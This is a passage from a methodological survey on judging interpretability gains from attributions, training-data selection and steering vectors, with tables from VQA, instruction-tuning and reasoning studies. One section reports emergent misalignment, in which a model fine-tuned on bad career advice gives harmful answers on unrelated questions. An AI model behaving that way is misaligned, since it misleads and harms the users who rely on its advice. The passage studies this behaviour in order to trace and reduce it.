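Dhaini and colleagues also scored the self-written explanations with two automatic measures of faithfulness. Choosing the most faithful explanations raised accuracy by about 1 point on average compared with choosing at random, and choosing the least faithful lowered it by 3.5 or 4.1 points, depending on the measure. These averages are only weak evidence that faithfulness helps. Under the second measure, the whole fall comes from a school mathematics benchmark, where accuracy dropped by 38 points. On the other five benchmarks, the least faithful explanations beat random ones by an average of 2.8 points, while the most faithful beat them by 1.1. The two measures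 also gave opposite results for about half of the explanations, so it is hard to say what either one selected.

In their clearest result, average accuracy was 4 to 10 points lower when each example came with an explanation written for a different example from the same benchmark than when the explanations matched. The size of the drop depended on who had written the explanations. As with the keywords, the text has to fit the question, but it apparently doesn't have to describe the model.

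### Training a model to look in the right place

Engineers can also use attributions in training. A gradient is a formula that they can differentiate, so they can add a term to the training loss (the quantity that training is meant to reduce) to push the model's attributions towards a target, such as the parts of a photograph that people looked at. This is called *explanation-based training*, and it is usually meant to make a model "right for the right reasons".

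Researchers have examined the idea closely in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a photograph. These models learn shortcuts from patterns in the answers. In one common dataset, the answer to about 40% of questions beginning "what sport" is tennis, so a model can do fairly well without using the picture. In a rearranged dataset called VQA-CP, the common answers differ between the training and test questions, so models that rely on such shortcuts score worse.

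The model in most of these experiments first detects objects in the photograph and represents each one as a list of numbers, *v*. Researchers measure the sensitivity of an answer *a* to object *i* by adding up the gradients for all the numbers in the list:

S(*a*, *v*ᵢ) = Σₖ ∂P(*a*) / ∂*v*ᵢₖ

It is a crude score, since numbers with opposite effects cancel out.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, used it to make a model's priorities match people's. Their targets came from an experiment in which volunteers sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer the question. These maps covered only about 6% of the data. The method, HINT, compares the detected objects in pairs and adds a penalty whenever the model ranks a pair in the opposite order from people:

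Loss = Σ over misranked pairs |S(*c*, *v*ᵣ) − S(*c*, *v*ₛ)| + λ × (ordinary loss)

Here *c* is the correct answer, *r* and *s* are the two objects, and λ sets how much ordinary accuracy counts.

Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, noticed that a model could satisfy such a loss and still go wrong. Asked what a man is eating, it might focus on the banana and answer "hot dog", because hot dogs were more common in training. Their method, SCR, has two extra losses. The first uses a set *I* of objects that people's explanations suggest are important, and requires at least one of them to matter more than everything outside the set:

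L₁ = min over *i* in *I* of Σ over *j* outside *I* of max(S(*c*, *v*ⱼ) − S(*c*, *v*ᵢ), 0)

The second takes the object *m* that comes closest to meeting this requirement. It also takes up to five wrong answers that the model ranks above the correct one, and penalises the model if they are more sensitive to *m* than the correct answer is:

L₂ = Σ over wrong answers *a* of w(*a*) × (S(*a*, *v*ₘ) − S(*c*, *v*ₘ))

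The weight w(*a*) is small when the two answers mean nearly the same thing, such as "cow" and "cattle".

HINT reached 46.7% on VQA-CP, about 7 points above the same model without it, and SCR reached 49.5%. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that HINT improved *visual grounding*, meaning the model based its answers on the relevant parts of the picture. Wu and Mooney's results already gave some reason for doubt, because SCR scored 48.5% without any human explanations, when they built the set *I* from objects mentioned in the question or answer.

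### Looking in the wrong place worked equally well

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) retrained both methods with false targets in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. To create irrelevant cues, they subtracted each human importance score from 1, so training pushed the model towards whatever people had ignored. To create random cues, they drew the scores from a uniform distribution, either once or again on every pass through the data. The figures are averages over five runs on VQA-CP.

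| Cues | HINT, test | HINT, training | SCR, test | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 40.1% | 84.0% | 40.1% | 84.0% |
| Human | 48.2% | 73.9% | 49.1% | 75.9% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 71.2% | 49.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 72.0% | 49.1% | 70.0% |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 71.9% | 49.2% | 69.6% |

Changing where the model was trained to look made no difference to test accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues checked this with Welch's t-test, which estimates how easily chance alone would produce a difference between two averages. Every version differed clearly from the ordinary model, with p-values of about zero. Comparisons between versions with different cues gave no p-value below 0.3. A high p-value doesn't prove that two methods are equal, but here the differences are at most 0.2 points. The versions also tended to succeed on the same questions. HINT with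 human cues and its false-cue versions were both right or both wrong on 90 to 92% of questions, compared with 84% for HINT with human cues and the ordinary model.

The drop in training accuracy suggests that both methods weakened the model's tendency to answer "no". "No" is a more common answer than "yes" in the training questions but a less common one in the test questions, so anything that weakens this tendency will raise the test score. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 41.1% to 65.2% with human cues and to 67.2% with irrelevant ones. On questions that ask for a number, many of which require the model to find and count objects, accuracy rose only from 12.0% to 13.8%. On the original dataset, where the answers that are common in training are also common in the test, both methods reduced accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. A model that had learned to use the image properly should have done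 well on both datasets.

Shrestha and colleagues tested this account by building a *regulariser*, an addition to training that discourages memorisation, with no cues in it at all. It trains the model to give a score of zero to every possible answer, including the correct one:

Loss = BCE(P, correct answers) + λ × BCE(P, 0)

BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a standard penalty for the mismatch between predictions and targets. The second term contains no information about what matters in the picture. With this term applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, the model scored 48.9% on VQA-CP, slightly above HINT.

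The human cues did move the attributions slightly in the intended direction. With HINT, the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human maps rose from 0.01 to 0.10, compared with about 0.05 for random cues. To check whether the model answered correctly for sound reasons, Shrestha and colleagues counted how often the object that most influenced a correct answer was missing from the three most relevant objects. It was missing for 70.24% of correct answers with HINT and 80.22% with SCR, both lower than with false cues. Alignment and accuracy both improved, but a paper reporting only those two results would have been wrong to credit the accuracy gain to the better alignment.

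### A case in which the explanations mattered

Explanation-based training may still work. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accepted the criticism of the earlier methods, designed a stronger one and tested it with the same random-cue control. They train the model to meet four goals besides ordinary accuracy. It should answer correctly when given only the important objects and be close to maximally unsure when given only the unimportant ones. Its attributions should be near zero for unimportant objects and match the supplied importance scores overall.

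One of the three datasets Ying and colleagues used, CLEVR-XAI, consists of computer-generated scenes, so the relevant objects are known exactly. They tested on questions with the same mix of types as in training and on questions with a different mix.

| Training on CLEVR-XAI | Same mix | Different mix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4% | 36.8% |
| Random objects hidden, no cues | 71.7% | 39.1% |
| HINT-style loss, correct cues | 71.3% | 38.0% |
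| SCR-style loss, correct cues | 71.5% | 37.3% |
| VisFIS, correct cues | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| VisFIS, random cues | 69.7% | 33.3% |

The content of the cues clearly matters here. Correct cues raise accuracy on both kinds of test, which we would not expect from a method that only unlearns a habit. Random cues lower accuracy. The older losses do not beat training that hides random objects and uses no cues, which agrees with Shrestha and colleagues.

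The fairer comparison for correct cues is with the best training that uses no cues, which leaves 4.7 points of the 7-point gain. The 10.5-point gap between correct and random cues overstates the benefit, because VisFIS with random cues harms the model by teaching it to ignore objects it needs. The advantage also shrank with a stronger model, LXMERT, whose accuracy on the different mix rose from 73.8% with ordinary training to 74.8%.

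How the cues helped is less clear. Ying and colleagues analysed 4 million individual predictions. When an attribution was faithful by their measures and closely matched the correct objects, the answer was right about 90% of the time. When it was faithful but matched poorly, the answer was right about 12.5% of the time. For unfaithful attributions, the match was almost no help in predicting whether the answer was right. They think this suggests that the training works by improving the match where attributions are faithful, though they note that the pattern isn't necessarily causal. That explanation fits poorly with another of their results, that the average match between attributions and correct objects was lower after full VisFIS training than after ordinary training (22.7 against 28.8, where 100 is perfect). The control shows that correct cues improved the model, but not that they did so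 by correcting its attributions.

Language models show a similar mixture of causes. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate conversations for qualities such as naturalness, using either scores alone or scores plus explanations written by other language models. The explanations helped in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. When the researchers replaced the explanations with random words from a dictionary, there was little or no consistent benefit. Random words drawn from the real explanations did better than no explanation, and better still when they came from explanations that accompanied the same score, but the real explanations worked best.

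Shah and colleagues suggest that the random words act as a regulariser. That may be part of the reason they help, but words taken from explanations of low scores, perhaps "robotic" or "repetitive", also reveal something about the score. Either way, the conclusion depends on the control. Nearly all of the improvement appears to come from coherent explanation when the control uses dictionary words, but a good part of it does not when the control uses words from the explanations themselves.

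### Controls to ask for

A single random control is thus not enough, particularly an easy one. *What Would Falsify It?* gives a striking example from work on activations: a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of an effect that had clearly beaten a random direction, as *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports. For attributions in prompts and in training, a reader should look for these runs:

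- The same examples or training data with the explanations deleted. This is the run AMPLIFY lacks, and nothing else separates the explanation from the choice of examples.
- A false explanation of the same length and format, made from similar material. For keywords, this means other words from the same question. For written explanations, it means explanations that belong to other examples.
- A sensible explanation that makes no use of the model's internals, such as keywords that a person or the model itself picks out. If it does as well as the attributions, the gain supports relevance and not faithfulness.
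- For training, irrelevant and random cues, together with a regulariser that uses no cues. The researchers should tune each of these as carefully as the real method, because a badly tuned control is easy to beat.
- Accuracy on the training data and on an ordinary test set as well as the shifted one. A method that helps only where the usual habits fail may have done nothing except weaken them.

A paper needs to compare real explanations with both false explanations and no explanation, because the two comparisons measure different things. False explanations can mislead a model, as random cues did in VisFIS, which makes the real ones look better than they are. Deleting the explanation avoids this, but it also removes the extra text or loss term, which might have helped by itself.

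With these runs in hand, a reader can estimate how much of a gain the explanation's content accounts for:

share = (score with real explanation − score with best control) / (score with real explanation − score with baseline)

For HINT with human cues, this ratio is (48.2 − 48.1) / (48.2 − 40.1), or about 1%, when random cues are the control. It is negative when the cue-free regulariser is the control. For VisFIS on the computer-generated scenes, it is about 67% when the best cue-free training is the control. For AMPLIFY, nobody can calculate it from the published results. The ratio is unreliable when the total gain is small, so researchers should also report the uncertainty of the numerator.

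## Checking gains from training data chosen by attribution

Researchers also use data attribution to choose training data. They score a pool of candidate examples, train a model on those with the highest scores, and report its accuracy. Beating a model trained on a random sample does not show that the scores are correct, because they usually estimate the effect of leaving an example out of training, which is only loosely related to whether the example is good training material.

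### The question that data attribution answers

To avoid retraining a model without each example in turn, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, borrowed an approximation from statistics, the *influence function*, which needs only the finished model. For a training example *z*, a test example *q* and *n* training examples in total:

change in L(*q*) when *z* is left out ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

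L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(*z*) lists how the loss on *z* would change with each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the gradients for *z* and *q* point the same way, training on *z* also helped with *q*, so leaving *z* out raises the loss on *q*. H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the final parameters. Multiplying by its inverse accounts for how the rest of the data constrains some parameters more than others.

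*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) points out that the formula assumes the loss is strictly convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks don't meet this assumption. H also has a row and a column for every parameter, so nobody can compute it exactly for a large model. Some methods, such as EK-FAC, approximate H, while others drop it and just compare gradients.

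A *datamodel* takes a more direct approach. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained many models on random subsets of the data and fitted one weight *w* per example, so that the weights of the examples in a subset S add up to the model's output:

output(S) ≈ Σ over *i* in S of *w*ᵢ

This treats each example as having the same effect whatever else is in the training set. The sums were still surprisingly accurate for a network that classifies small photographs, almost perfectly matching the average outputs of models trained on new subsets. But fitting the weights can require training tens of thousands of models. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced an alternative that needs only a handful. A later theoretical analysis, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), concludes that treating the network as linear, one of TRAK's shortcuts, adds substantial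 error but still separates very influential examples from uninfluential ones. Another shortcut, compressing the gradients, can destroy even this distinction if the compression goes too far.

### Two tests that can disagree

Park and colleagues also proposed a test of the counterfactual claim, the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and train a model on each. To predict each model's output, they add up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual outputs:

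LDS = ρ(actual outputs, summed scores)

The rank correlation is 1 if the predictions put the models in exactly the right order and about 0 if the scores are useless. Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 retrained models are usually enough, but that is too many for a large language model. Training a single model on the top-scoring examples and reporting its accuracy takes much less compute.

The two tests can disagree. Suppose the film-review model starts at 60% accuracy and researchers have four more reviews to train it on. Reviews A and B are near copies that teach it to recognise sarcasm. Either one adds 20 points, but using both adds no more than using one. Review C adds 4 points and review D adds 2. Method 1 scores reviews A, B, C and D at 0, 0, 4 and 2, and method 2 scores them at 10, 5, 6 and 1.

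| Review left out | Actual accuracy | Sum of method 1's scores | Sum of method 2's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86% | 6 | 12 |
| B | 86% | 6 | 17 |
| C | 82% | 2 | 16 |
| D | 84% | 4 | 21 |

Method 1 ranks the four models perfectly, for an LDS of 1, while method 2 has an LDS of −0.21. But if the researchers can train on only two reviews, method 1 selects C and D, and training on them gives 66%, while method 2 selects A and C, which give 84%.

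Method 1's scores correctly measure the effect of removing one review from a nearly complete set, since leaving out A changes nothing as long as B is there. Selection, however, builds a small set from nothing. Subset size affects the LDS for the same reason. With training sets of two reviews instead of three, method 1's LDS would fall to 0.09 and method 2's would rise to 0.39.

Finding data that teaches a skill is different from finding the data that led to a particular output. Many different sets of examples could teach a model to recognise sarcasm, and a selection method succeeds if it finds any of them. Explaining an output requires finding the examples that influenced it in one training run, which may include coincidences that nobody would choose as teaching material. In many selection experiments, the model hasn't trained on most of the candidates when researchers score them, so those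 candidates can't have caused any of its outputs.

### What happened when researchers trained on the selected data

*DsDm* (Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry, 2024) reported one of the strongest early results. It used TRAK to estimate datamodels for small language models with 125 million parameters. It then selected, from about 217 million passages of web text, those predicted to most improve performance on three tasks: completing passages, reading comprehension and trivia. A model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on this selection matched, on average over 15 benchmarks, a larger model trained on random text with twice the compute.

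Two standard methods that select text by its similarity to a target did no better than random selection. They still did no better when Engstrom and colleagues gave them the same three target tasks, so the choice of tasks alone can't explain the gain. The researchers also trained on the passages with the worst scores for reading comprehension and got worse results than with random passages. This is a useful check because correct scores should identify harmful data as well as helpful data.

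The selected examples were hard to interpret. Those chosen for reading comprehension included a sofa advertisement and a dictionary entry that turned into repetitive gibberish. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to improve the model, but reading them would do little to explain why they helped.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, applied a similar idea to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a language model to follow requests. They first trained the model on a random 5% of about 270,000 examples. They then compared the update that each candidate would cause with the gradient for a few examples of the target task, and kept the 5% that matched best. BM25, one of their baselines, is a classic search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

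| Benchmark | Random 5% | BM25 5% | LESS 5% | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.5 | 47.6 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| TyDiQA (questions in nine languages) | 52.7 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 38.9 | 39.8 | 41.5 | 43.2 |

LESS clearly improves on random selection, but Xia and colleagues do not offer this as proof that it explains the model. They write that their measure of influence "does not permit counterfactual reasoning". They also report that a model with 14 million parameters could select useful data for much larger models, even though it could not do the tasks itself.

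Later comparisons were less favourable. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, compared ways of selecting 10,000 examples from 200,000 for each of seven tasks. LESS averaged 44.2, against 42.2 for a random sample balanced across data sources. But RDS+, which compares the model's activations on each candidate with its activations on the target examples, averaged 46.4. On programming, LESS scored 19.6, against 27.9 for balanced random selection. Only the random selection figures are averages over several runs. When the pool grew to 5.8 million examples, LESS required too much compute to run, and four of the other six selection methods did worse than they had with the smaller pool.

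Xia and colleagues had tested a similar activation baseline and found it worse than random selection on all three benchmarks. Their version used the activations at the last position of each text, while RDS+ takes a weighted average over all positions. This probably explains part of the difference in results, and it shows how much a claim to beat simpler methods can depend on the effort put into those simpler methods.

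Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, tested the scores more directly. They sorted candidates into ten groups by distance from the target examples, trained a model on 500 examples from each group, and measured the loss on the target examples. With LESS, the loss rose steadily with distance, as it should. It showed no consistent pattern with RDS+ or with a text-embedding model, which compares texts by general similarity of meaning. Yet on four of the five tasks, the closest group according to the text-embedding model gave better task performance than the closest group according to LESS, despite a much higher loss. Judging by task scores alone would therefore have favored the method whose distances predicted the loss less well. Randomly chosen data also often matched or beat popular selection methods, especially when the researchers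 selected more examples.

### Ranking the same methods on several uses

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores data attribution methods on three uses. For selection, a model is trained on the data the method chooses and then tested. For filtering, the method must find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. For tracing facts, it must find the training texts that support a statement. The table shows results for models with 8 billion parameters. The selection figures are averages over three benchmarks, and in the other columns a perfect score is 1.

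| Method | Selection | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples, with refusals added | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 61.8% | – | – | – |
| BM25 | 60.7% | – | – | 0.31 |
| Similarity of activations | 62.1% | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Similarity of gradients | 60.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| LESS | 61.2% | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| WildGuard (safety classifier) | – | 0.83 | 0.82 | – |

The methods rank differently on the two tasks. Comparing gradients was the worst for selection but tied for the best at tracing facts. The selection differences are small, and random samples differed by up to 1.5 points on a single benchmark, so it would be unwise to rank the methods by the selection column.

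The "refusals" column is the most worrying for safety uses. For this test, Jiao and colleagues added harmless training examples in which the model refuses a toxic request. The similarity methods often flagged these as unsafe, apparently because they resemble the unsafe examples in style. WildGuard, a language model that is trained to recognise harmful text and does not estimate influence, hardly got worse.

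Two methods with equal accuracy may give different explanations. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven models. Gradient-based, activation-based and word-overlap methods ranked the full training data very differently. Schoenegger and Roth suggest the methods can still perform similarly because they often rank pairs of examples in the same order. An accuracy score therefore can't show which method's account of the training data is right.

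### Tracing a fact to its source

Finding a text that states a fact is also different from finding a text that made the model more likely to state it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all 365 million passages that an 8-billion-parameter model had trained on. At least one of BM25's top ten passages supported the fact for 84.5% of about 5,400 facts, compared with 51.5% for their own gradient method, TrackStar.

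They then gave the model one extra training step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the target answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. Some of the influential passages didn't mention the fact. For example, the model correctly answered that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and TrackStar's top passage was about a California professor called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have guessed the city from the name, and if so, this passage explains the answer better than an obituary of Shumye would. But an extra step at the end of training only measures the effect of adding a passage, and doesn't show how the model would have answered if it had never trained on that passage.

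In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so that they knew for certain which documents taught each fact. TRAK recovered about 90% of the sources when one document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 differently worded documents did. Documents that imitated the wording of the question reduced this to almost nothing. BM25 did well throughout because each invented function had a unique name.

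Because Yu and colleagues knew the right answers, they could work out what had gone wrong. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct next word, the usual training loss has this gradient:

∇(−log *p*) = (1 − *p*) × ∇(−log[*p*/(1 − *p*)])

Once a model has learned a fact well, *p* is close to 1 and the gradient is close to zero for exactly the words that state the fact. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes the remaining signal. Yu and colleagues switched to the loss on the right of the equation, which doesn't have this problem, and kept only the highest-scoring words in each document. This raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

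Recall is not a strict test of the leave-one-out question either, because when 50 documents teach the same fact, leaving out any one of them should change very little. Removing many documents together avoids this problem. On a separate set of real facts, Yu and colleagues removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model. Factual accuracy fell by 8% with the original loss and by 40% with the new one.

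### Finding the examples behind unsafe behaviour

Removal and retraining can also test safety claims. Models trained on a narrow kind of bad advice sometimes start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of its answers to test questions were then misaligned. They tried different ways of choosing a fifth of the examples to remove, and retrained the model 12 times for each.

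| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | about 45% |
| Most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| Most harmful fifth, according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful fifth, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

This is much better evidence for data attribution than a gain in accuracy. The scores predicted the direction of the change at both ends of the ranking, and neither random removal nor a harmfulness rating had the same effect. WildGuard is a weaker baseline here than it could be, because every example was harmful and Paulo and colleagues had not calibrated it to rank them. The effect is also modest, since removing the most influential fifth of the examples still left a badly misaligned model. The method had therefore not isolated a small group of examples that caused the misalignment. Training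 on only the least influential fifth also reduced bad career advice, the narrow task itself, from about 95% to just under 80%, which suggests that the scores partly measure how strongly an example teaches that task.

Paulo and colleagues also used one model's scores to train other models. The scores still helped, but they worked best on the model that had produced them, as one would expect if they describe how that model learns. The LESS results don't show this pattern. Mistral-7B scored 61.7 on TyDiQA with data chosen using Llama-2-7B's gradients and 60.3 with data chosen using its own. On BBH it scored 56.0 either way. It did better with data chosen using its own gradients only on MMLU, by 1.2 points.

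## Checking gains from steering or editing a model

Researchers usually take a steering vector from the same model they then steer. This avoids AMPLIFY's problem, where the keywords described one model and the accuracy gain was in another. Steering is also an intervention, so adding the vector must be what causes any reliable change in the score. But a vector can raise a score for reasons unrelated to its label, and researchers usually try many vectors and settings before they report one.

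### How to build and apply a steering vector

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token (a word or part of a word), it keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Each layer reads these numbers and updates them by adding its output to them. Researchers add the steering vector to the activations at one layer.

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, used the most common procedure to study backtracking, where a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another. They worked with a small reasoning model, trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers.

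1. They collected two sets of text. The model wrote out its reasoning on 300 problems, and another language model, GPT-4o, marked the sentences where it backtracked.
2. They recorded the model's activations at one layer. The best positions turned out to be 8 to 13 tokens *before* the backtracking began.
3. They subtracted one average from the other: **v** = (mean activation before backtracking) − (mean activation over all the reasoning).
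4. They added a multiple of the result while the model wrote: **h′** = **h** + α**v**, where **h** is the original activation and α is the strength.
5. They tried different layers and strengths. Layer 10 of 32 worked best.

With an SAE, a researcher skips the subtraction and uses the direction the SAE learned for one feature. Strength is then usually measured in multiples of the feature's highest recorded activation. The researcher still has to pick a layer and a strength, and also a feature from tens of thousands.

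### How the search for a setting can create a gain

Suppose a vector is useless but disturbs the model enough to change the result on 10% of questions, for better as often as for worse. On a test of 300 questions, the steered score will differ from the unsteered one by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(300 × 0.1) / 300 ≈ 1.8 percentage points.

If researchers try 20 such settings and report the best, they should expect a gain of about 1.87 × 1.8 ≈ 3.4 points, because the largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. This assumes the settings are independent. Neighbouring layers and strengths behave alike, so the real figure would be lower, though still above zero.

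Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, searched for good features and settings on 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and reported accuracy on the same 300. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 3.0 points on three models, which is seven to nine questions. To show that the 300 were typical, they compared unsteered accuracy on these questions with accuracy on the full set of 1,319. For one model the two figures were 60.3% and 54.7%, a gap more than twice that model's gain. Even a perfect match would have done little to show that the gains would hold on other questions, because the settings were fitted to these 300. Accuracy also rose on most of the other benchmarks, but the largest gain, 4.8 points, was on the benchmark that supplied the 100 problems used to find the features.

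Changing only the steering strength can change a score substantially. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) steered a small reasoning model with a vector for reflection, meaning passages where the model stops to check or reconsider. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the unsteered model scored 18.2%, while the steered model scored between 3.8% and 42.6% depending on the strength. They sensibly chose the strength using separate questions, but they used MATH-500 itself to choose another setting, which decides what text goes into the vector.

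The vector worked best in this experiment at a negative strength, which suppressed reflection. The model could write only 1,024 tokens per question, and when Zhuang and colleagues raised the limit to 4,096, the unsteered score rose to 60.8%. Their final vector reached 78.4% under the higher limit, with answers about a third shorter. Adding "use less reflection" to the prompt gave 67.2%. Much of the gain probably comes from finishing before the limit, which is useful but is not better reasoning. A run with a far higher limit would show how much of the gain remains.

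Researchers can remove the gain from tuning by choosing every setting on questions that are not in the test set. They can also run the same search over layers and strengths with a random vector, then compare its best result with that of the method's vector. This takes more work, but it also shows the effect of disturbing the model by itself.

### Truth directions

Two 2023 papers popularized accuracy gains as evidence that steering works. Both used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

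*Inference-Time Intervention*, by Kenneth Li and colleagues, trained a small classifier on each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) to tell true answers from false ones. It then shifted the activations of the heads with the most accurate classifiers in the direction of true answers. The Alpaca model's truthfulness score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. *Representation Engineering*, by Andy Zou and colleagues, derived directions from contrasting prompts, such as instructions to be honest or dishonest, and also reported large gains on the benchmark's multiple-choice version.

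These directions had a real effect, because a doubled score is too large to attribute to a search over settings, and random directions did little in the first paper. It is harder to say whether these directions represent truth. The correct answer in TruthfulQA is often a denial that anything surprising happens, so a direction for scepticism or cautious wording would also raise the score. Whether the benchmark measures honesty at all, or mainly knowledge, is a separate problem. The gain supports the claim that the direction makes a model answer such questions better, but the name "truth direction" claims more than that.

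### Reasoning features

Researchers have since made similar claims about reasoning. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features in the same small reasoning model that Ward and colleagues steered. They listed ten words that signal hesitation or reconsideration in the model's output, and ranked features by how active they were around those words. They inspected the top 200 by hand and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then amplified some of these and tested the model on two maths benchmarks (AIME 2024 and MATH-500) and one science benchmark (GPQA Diamond).

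| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per answer on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12,400 |
| No. 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12,000 |
| No. 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14,700 |
| No. 16441 | 60.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% | 14,000 |
| No. 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11,100 |

The paper's headline gains are 13.4 points on AIME, 2.2 on MATH-500 and 4 on GPQA. Each is the best result in its column, and no single feature produced all three. Galichin and colleagues used MATH-500 to choose the steering strength and then tested all 46 features on it to choose among them, so the tuning problem affects the MATH-500 gain twice. It affects the AIME gain less, but AIME has only 30 questions, so 13.4 points is four questions. Even if steering made no correct answers wrong, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in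 eight, and this gain was the largest among ten features.

Galichin and colleagues compared steering only with no steering, not with steering randomly chosen features. They attributed the gains to longer reasoning, but the feature with the largest gain on AIME made the answers slightly shorter. They raised accuracy by amplifying reflection, whereas Zhuang and colleagues raised it by suppressing reflection. Both could be right, since the models and token limits differ. But if weakening reflection can also raise scores, a higher score can't be a general sign that someone has found and strengthened the mechanism behind reasoning.

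The paper's better evidence comes from an experiment that doesn't measure accuracy. Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs on the ordinary model from which the reasoning model was made. None of the 46 features appeared in these SAEs, and only 4% did when the ordinary model read reasoning text. When the reasoning model read reasoning text, 51 to 60% appeared. This suggests that reasoning training produced the features, but it doesn't show what they do.

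Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, aimed not to explain a model but to make it adopt a chosen strategy, such as backtracking or checking an answer by another method. They kept SAE features that raise the probability of words typical of a strategy, then ranked them by whether a language model judged that the steered text showed the strategy more clearly. They set the steering strength on validation questions, without using the benchmark, by lowering it until the model stopped repeating itself.

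Fang and colleagues' abstract reports "a 7% absolute accuracy improvement", but they measured it only on answers they already knew were wrong. They added the word "wait" to make the model continue, then steered what followed. On average, steering corrected 7 percentage points more of these answers than adding "wait" alone, and 5 points more than an ordinary steering vector. On MATH-500, one of the two models had given 495 wrong answers out of 4,000. Adding "wait" alone corrected 21% of them, and steering corrected 33%. The difference is about 59 answers, or 1.5 points of accuracy over the whole benchmark. A real user wouldn't know which answers were wrong, and steering might make some right answers wrong.

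Another system, trained on examples of successful corrections, chose which of 15 features to use for each problem. Some of the gain may therefore come from good choices rather than from the features matching their labels. Giving the same system 15 random vectors to choose from would show how much of the gain comes from the choices alone.

### Trying to break a reasoning feature

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* takes the opposite approach and tries to prove the labels wrong. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, begin with an argument about why an SAE might pick up words instead of reasoning. Training penalises an SAE for every feature it uses, so it favours whatever it can describe cheaply. They model an activation as

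**h** = *a***v**₁ + *b***g**

Here **v**₁ is a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and **g** is everything else about the reasoning, which varies from case to case and is spread over many directions. In Ma and colleagues' idealised SAE, the penalty λ shrinks each coordinate by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero. Suppose the cue and the rest both have length 1, the rest covers 100 directions, and λ is 0.4. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. A typical coordinate of the rest is about 0.1, so around 95% of them are set to zero, and about 1% of the rest's squared length survives. The SAE then has a clean feature for "wait" but almost nothing for the accompanying reasoning. Real SAEs are more complicated, and Ma and colleagues offer this example only as motivation for their experiments.

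They ran those experiments in 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning text. For each configuration, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, the same method several earlier papers had used to find "reasoning features". They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text. A feature that detects reasoning should not respond to three stray words, but 45% to 90% of the features did, depending on the configuration.

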